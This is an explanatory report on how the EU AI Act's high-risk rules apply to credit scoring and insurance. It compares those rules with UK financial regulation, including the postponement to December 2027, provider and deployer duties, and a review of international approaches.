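The European Union has written the kind of rules that Mills advised the UK against. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers every sector and sets stricter duties for riskier uses. The Act classes two financial uses as high-risk: judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk or setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance. Both the companies that build these systems and the firms that use them will have duties, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date they start to apply to these uses.

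### Which financial uses are high-risk

The Act classes a use as high-risk because of the harm it could do to people. A credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract, and a model trained on past lending can repeat past discrimination. AI systems used for life and health insurance could lead to "financial exclusion and discrimination" if companies design or use them badly, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

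The high-risk category excludes some of the AI systems used in finance. The Act's list, which the website SpringLex reproduces, leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page of examples, covers other cases. A credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even if a different company uses the score to decide on the mortgage. A chatbot that helps someone fill in the credit application is not high-risk, and neither is a system that only values the house offered as security. A model that decides whether to accept a life insurance applicant is high-risk, but one that checks health insurance claims is not, although a wrongly rejected claim could hurt a customer just as much.

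Home and motor insurance aren't on the high-risk list. In the EU, the home insurer that charged Bill £120 more than Anne would have no high-risk duties for its pricing model, and neither would a firm whose AI agent moves people's savings. For these uses the EU relies mainly on general consumer, data-protection and financial law, much as the UK does. The Act adds some transparency rules, such as a requirement to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

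Firms in the EU also depend on guidance to know how the rules apply to them. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category on 19 May 2026 "after various delays". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

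### What the builder and the lender owe

For a credit scoring system, the company that builds it (the "provider" in the Act) must:

- identify the system's risks and reduce them throughout its life;
- use relevant and representative data, and check it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination;
- keep technical documentation and make the system log its own activity;
- give lenders instructions that explain how accurate the system is and where it may fail;
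- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it;
- make it suitably accurate and secure;
- assess whether it complies, register it in an EU database, and then monitor it and report serious incidents.

According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, outside bodies assess only biometric systems among the uses on the Act's list. The builder of a credit model does the assessment itself, so no official will approve the model before it goes on sale.

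The lender (the "deployer") has a shorter list. It must:

- follow the builder's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the Act's text on Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
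- assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, a duty that activeMind.legal reproduces from the Act;
- explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to people it seriously affects, if they ask, as the Austrian regulator describes in RTR's *Deployer obligations*.

Checking for racial bias is difficult without data on race, which the law normally restricts. As well as imposing duties on builders and lenders, the amended AI Act lets them use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would work. They must keep the data under strict security and delete it afterwards.

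The Act also partly addresses Carl Ireland's complaint that lenders are liable for models they can't inspect. A company that supplies a model for use inside a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. If a bank turns a general-purpose tool into a credit scorer, the bank takes on the builder's duties. The tool's original developer must then disclose known failures and give the bank access for testing. The developer is exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do with a sentence in its terms of use.

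### How this fits with EU financial rules

Banks and insurers in the EU already have to follow rules on governance and record-keeping, and the Act lets them reuse much of their compliance work. A bank that meets the financial rules on internal governance is treated as meeting the Act's duty to monitor the AI system. It can keep the system's logs with its other regulatory records under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Since the 2026 amendments, a bank can also use parts of its data-protection impact assessment in its fundamental rights assessment.

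National financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act against banks and insurers. The amendments gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the new law, lists financial institutions among the areas where national authorities keep jurisdiction. Banks should therefore deal mostly with officials who already know their business.

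### One credit model under both regimes

The bought-in credit model that wrongly refused 800 applicants a month would face different rules in the EU and the UK. The table compares the AI Act with the main UK rules and leaves out the EU's data-protection and consumer credit law.

| | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | UK rules now |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder owes | Testing, documentation, registration and monitoring | What its contract with the bank requires |
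| What the bank owes applicants | Notice that it uses AI, and an explanation on request | Consumer Duty protection, and data-protection rights over automated decisions |
| What the bank owes regulators | An impact assessment, human oversight and logs | Evidence of control, and managers who took reasonable steps |
| When they must show it | Before sale and first use, then during use | Mostly when a supervisor asks or something goes wrong |
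| Who enforces it | The financial supervisor for the bank, usually another national authority for the builder | The FCA and PRA, with the ICO for personal data |

Suppose the supplier sold the model to an Irish bank in 2028 and later installed the same faulty update. If the update counted as a substantial change, it would need a new assessment before release. The check for discrimination might still miss the problem, because self-employed people aren't a protected group, but the duties on accuracy and representative data could catch it.

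The right to an explanation might help more. An applicant could ask why the bank refused her and learn that her uneven income had counted heavily against her. If even 5% of the 800 asked, the bank would give 40 similar answers in a month, which would be a good reason to investigate. Unlike the UK's rights over automated decisions, the EU right also covers decisions that an employee makes based on the score.

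The UK has no equivalent of the EU's direct duties on builders of AI systems or its registration requirement. It also has no general duty to tell applicants about the AI when a person makes the final decision. Its closest equivalent to the fundamental rights assessment is the assessment that data-protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data.

UK rules also require many of the other results. The PRA expects large banks to list, test and monitor their models, including those they buy, and the FCA, under its Consumer Duty, expects firms to notice when a group of customers does worse than others. A well-run UK bank should already have most of the evidence that the Act requires of a lender, though it may have to reorganise that evidence. A small lender regulated only by the FCA would have more to add.

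UK rules, unlike the AI Act, also make a named manager personally liable and require products to offer fair value. A model could meet all the Act's requirements on accuracy, data and oversight and still help to sell a loan that is poor value.

### When a UK firm falls under the Act

Mills notes that the Act applies outside the EU's borders. Its reach depends on where a company sells or uses the system, and on where someone uses the result:

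- A software company in London that sells a credit scoring system to a German bank has the builder's duties, and must appoint a representative in the EU.
- A UK bank's Dublin branch that scores Irish applicants has the lender's duties.
- A UK bank that scores people in Spain from an office in Leeds is probably covered too, because it uses the score to make a lending decision in the EU.
- A UK bank that lends only in the UK is outside the Act, even if the applicant is a French citizen or the model came from Paris.

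The bank in the last case could still benefit if its supplier sells the same model in the EU. The supplier would then have to produce test results and instructions for its EU customers, and the bank could ask for copies. This would be particularly useful to small UK lenders.

### What the postponement shows

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, a week before Mills reported. The amending law came into force on 27 July. It gave builders and users of credit and insurance systems until 2 December 2027 to comply, and companies that put AI into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, until 2 August 2028.

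Nikhil Rathi had cited the pause to support his argument that AI moves too fast for legislation, but the European Union gave different reasons in the law itself. The technical standards that builders need were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the standards, builders would know that their data had to be representative, but not which tests would prove it. UK firms have much the same complaint about "reasonable steps".

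The delay shows that broad duties can take years to become usable when they depend on detailed standards. This is a drawback of the EU's method, and it left firms preparing for a deadline that was postponed in its final week. But the delay doesn't show that AI had made the duties obsolete, because legislators kept both financial uses on the high-risk list and left the main requirements largely unchanged.

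Another part of the amending law gives Rathi better support, because it covers a case where AI had outpaced the Act. It bans AI systems that create sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, on the grounds that technology and society had changed since the EU adopted the Act in 2024. But legislators needed only about two years to agree the ban, which takes effect on 2 December 2026.

The delay also gives builders more time to use an exemption for older systems. If a builder puts a credit model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. A builder could rush out a model in November 2027 and then put off improving it, because a redesign would trigger all the duties. The Consumer Duty applies to old and new models alike.

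### The wider comparison in the review

Mills compares eight jurisdictions in his annex on international approaches. He sorts them by whether their rules cover the whole economy or one sector, and by whether those rules are prescriptive, outcomes-based or voluntary. He finds broad agreement on principles such as transparency and accountability, but describes regulation as "increasingly fragmented with no international consensus anticipated by 2030".

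The annex doesn't rank the approaches. Mills credits the EU with a harmonised framework and basic legal certainty, but says its overlap with financial rules makes the framework complex to implement. He credits the UK with flexibility, but lists a "potential need to ensure regulatory clarity" as a weakness, as he does for Japan and Hong Kong. He doesn't mention that the EU's high-risk duties hadn't yet taken effect.

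Singapore also leaves AI in finance to its financial regulator, but relies on voluntary guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has worked with the industry to build guidance and practical toolkits around the principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Mills thinks this approach depends on trust between institutions and might not suit countries with different markets. The UK falls between Singapore and the EU because it has no AI rulebook, but its Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime are binding.

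Mills also compares how governments encourage firms to adopt AI. He calls the UK's approach "regulator-led experimentation" and the EU's "compliance-led capability building". The annex has no figures on whether either approach leads to more adoption or better results for customers.

No published study appears to make that comparison either. Comparing consumer outcomes would be premature because the high-risk rules do not yet protect any EU borrower. Adoption is easier to measure, but a fair comparison would require asking similar firms in the UK and the EU the same questions. EU firms may also have changed their plans before the rules applied.

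The best test might be to study a lender that uses the same model in Ireland and the UK. Researchers could compare how many applications it wrongly refuses in each country, how many complaints succeed and how long it takes to correct a faulty update, before and after December 2027. They would have to allow for other differences between the two markets and for older models that remain exempt, so a clear result is unlikely before 2029.
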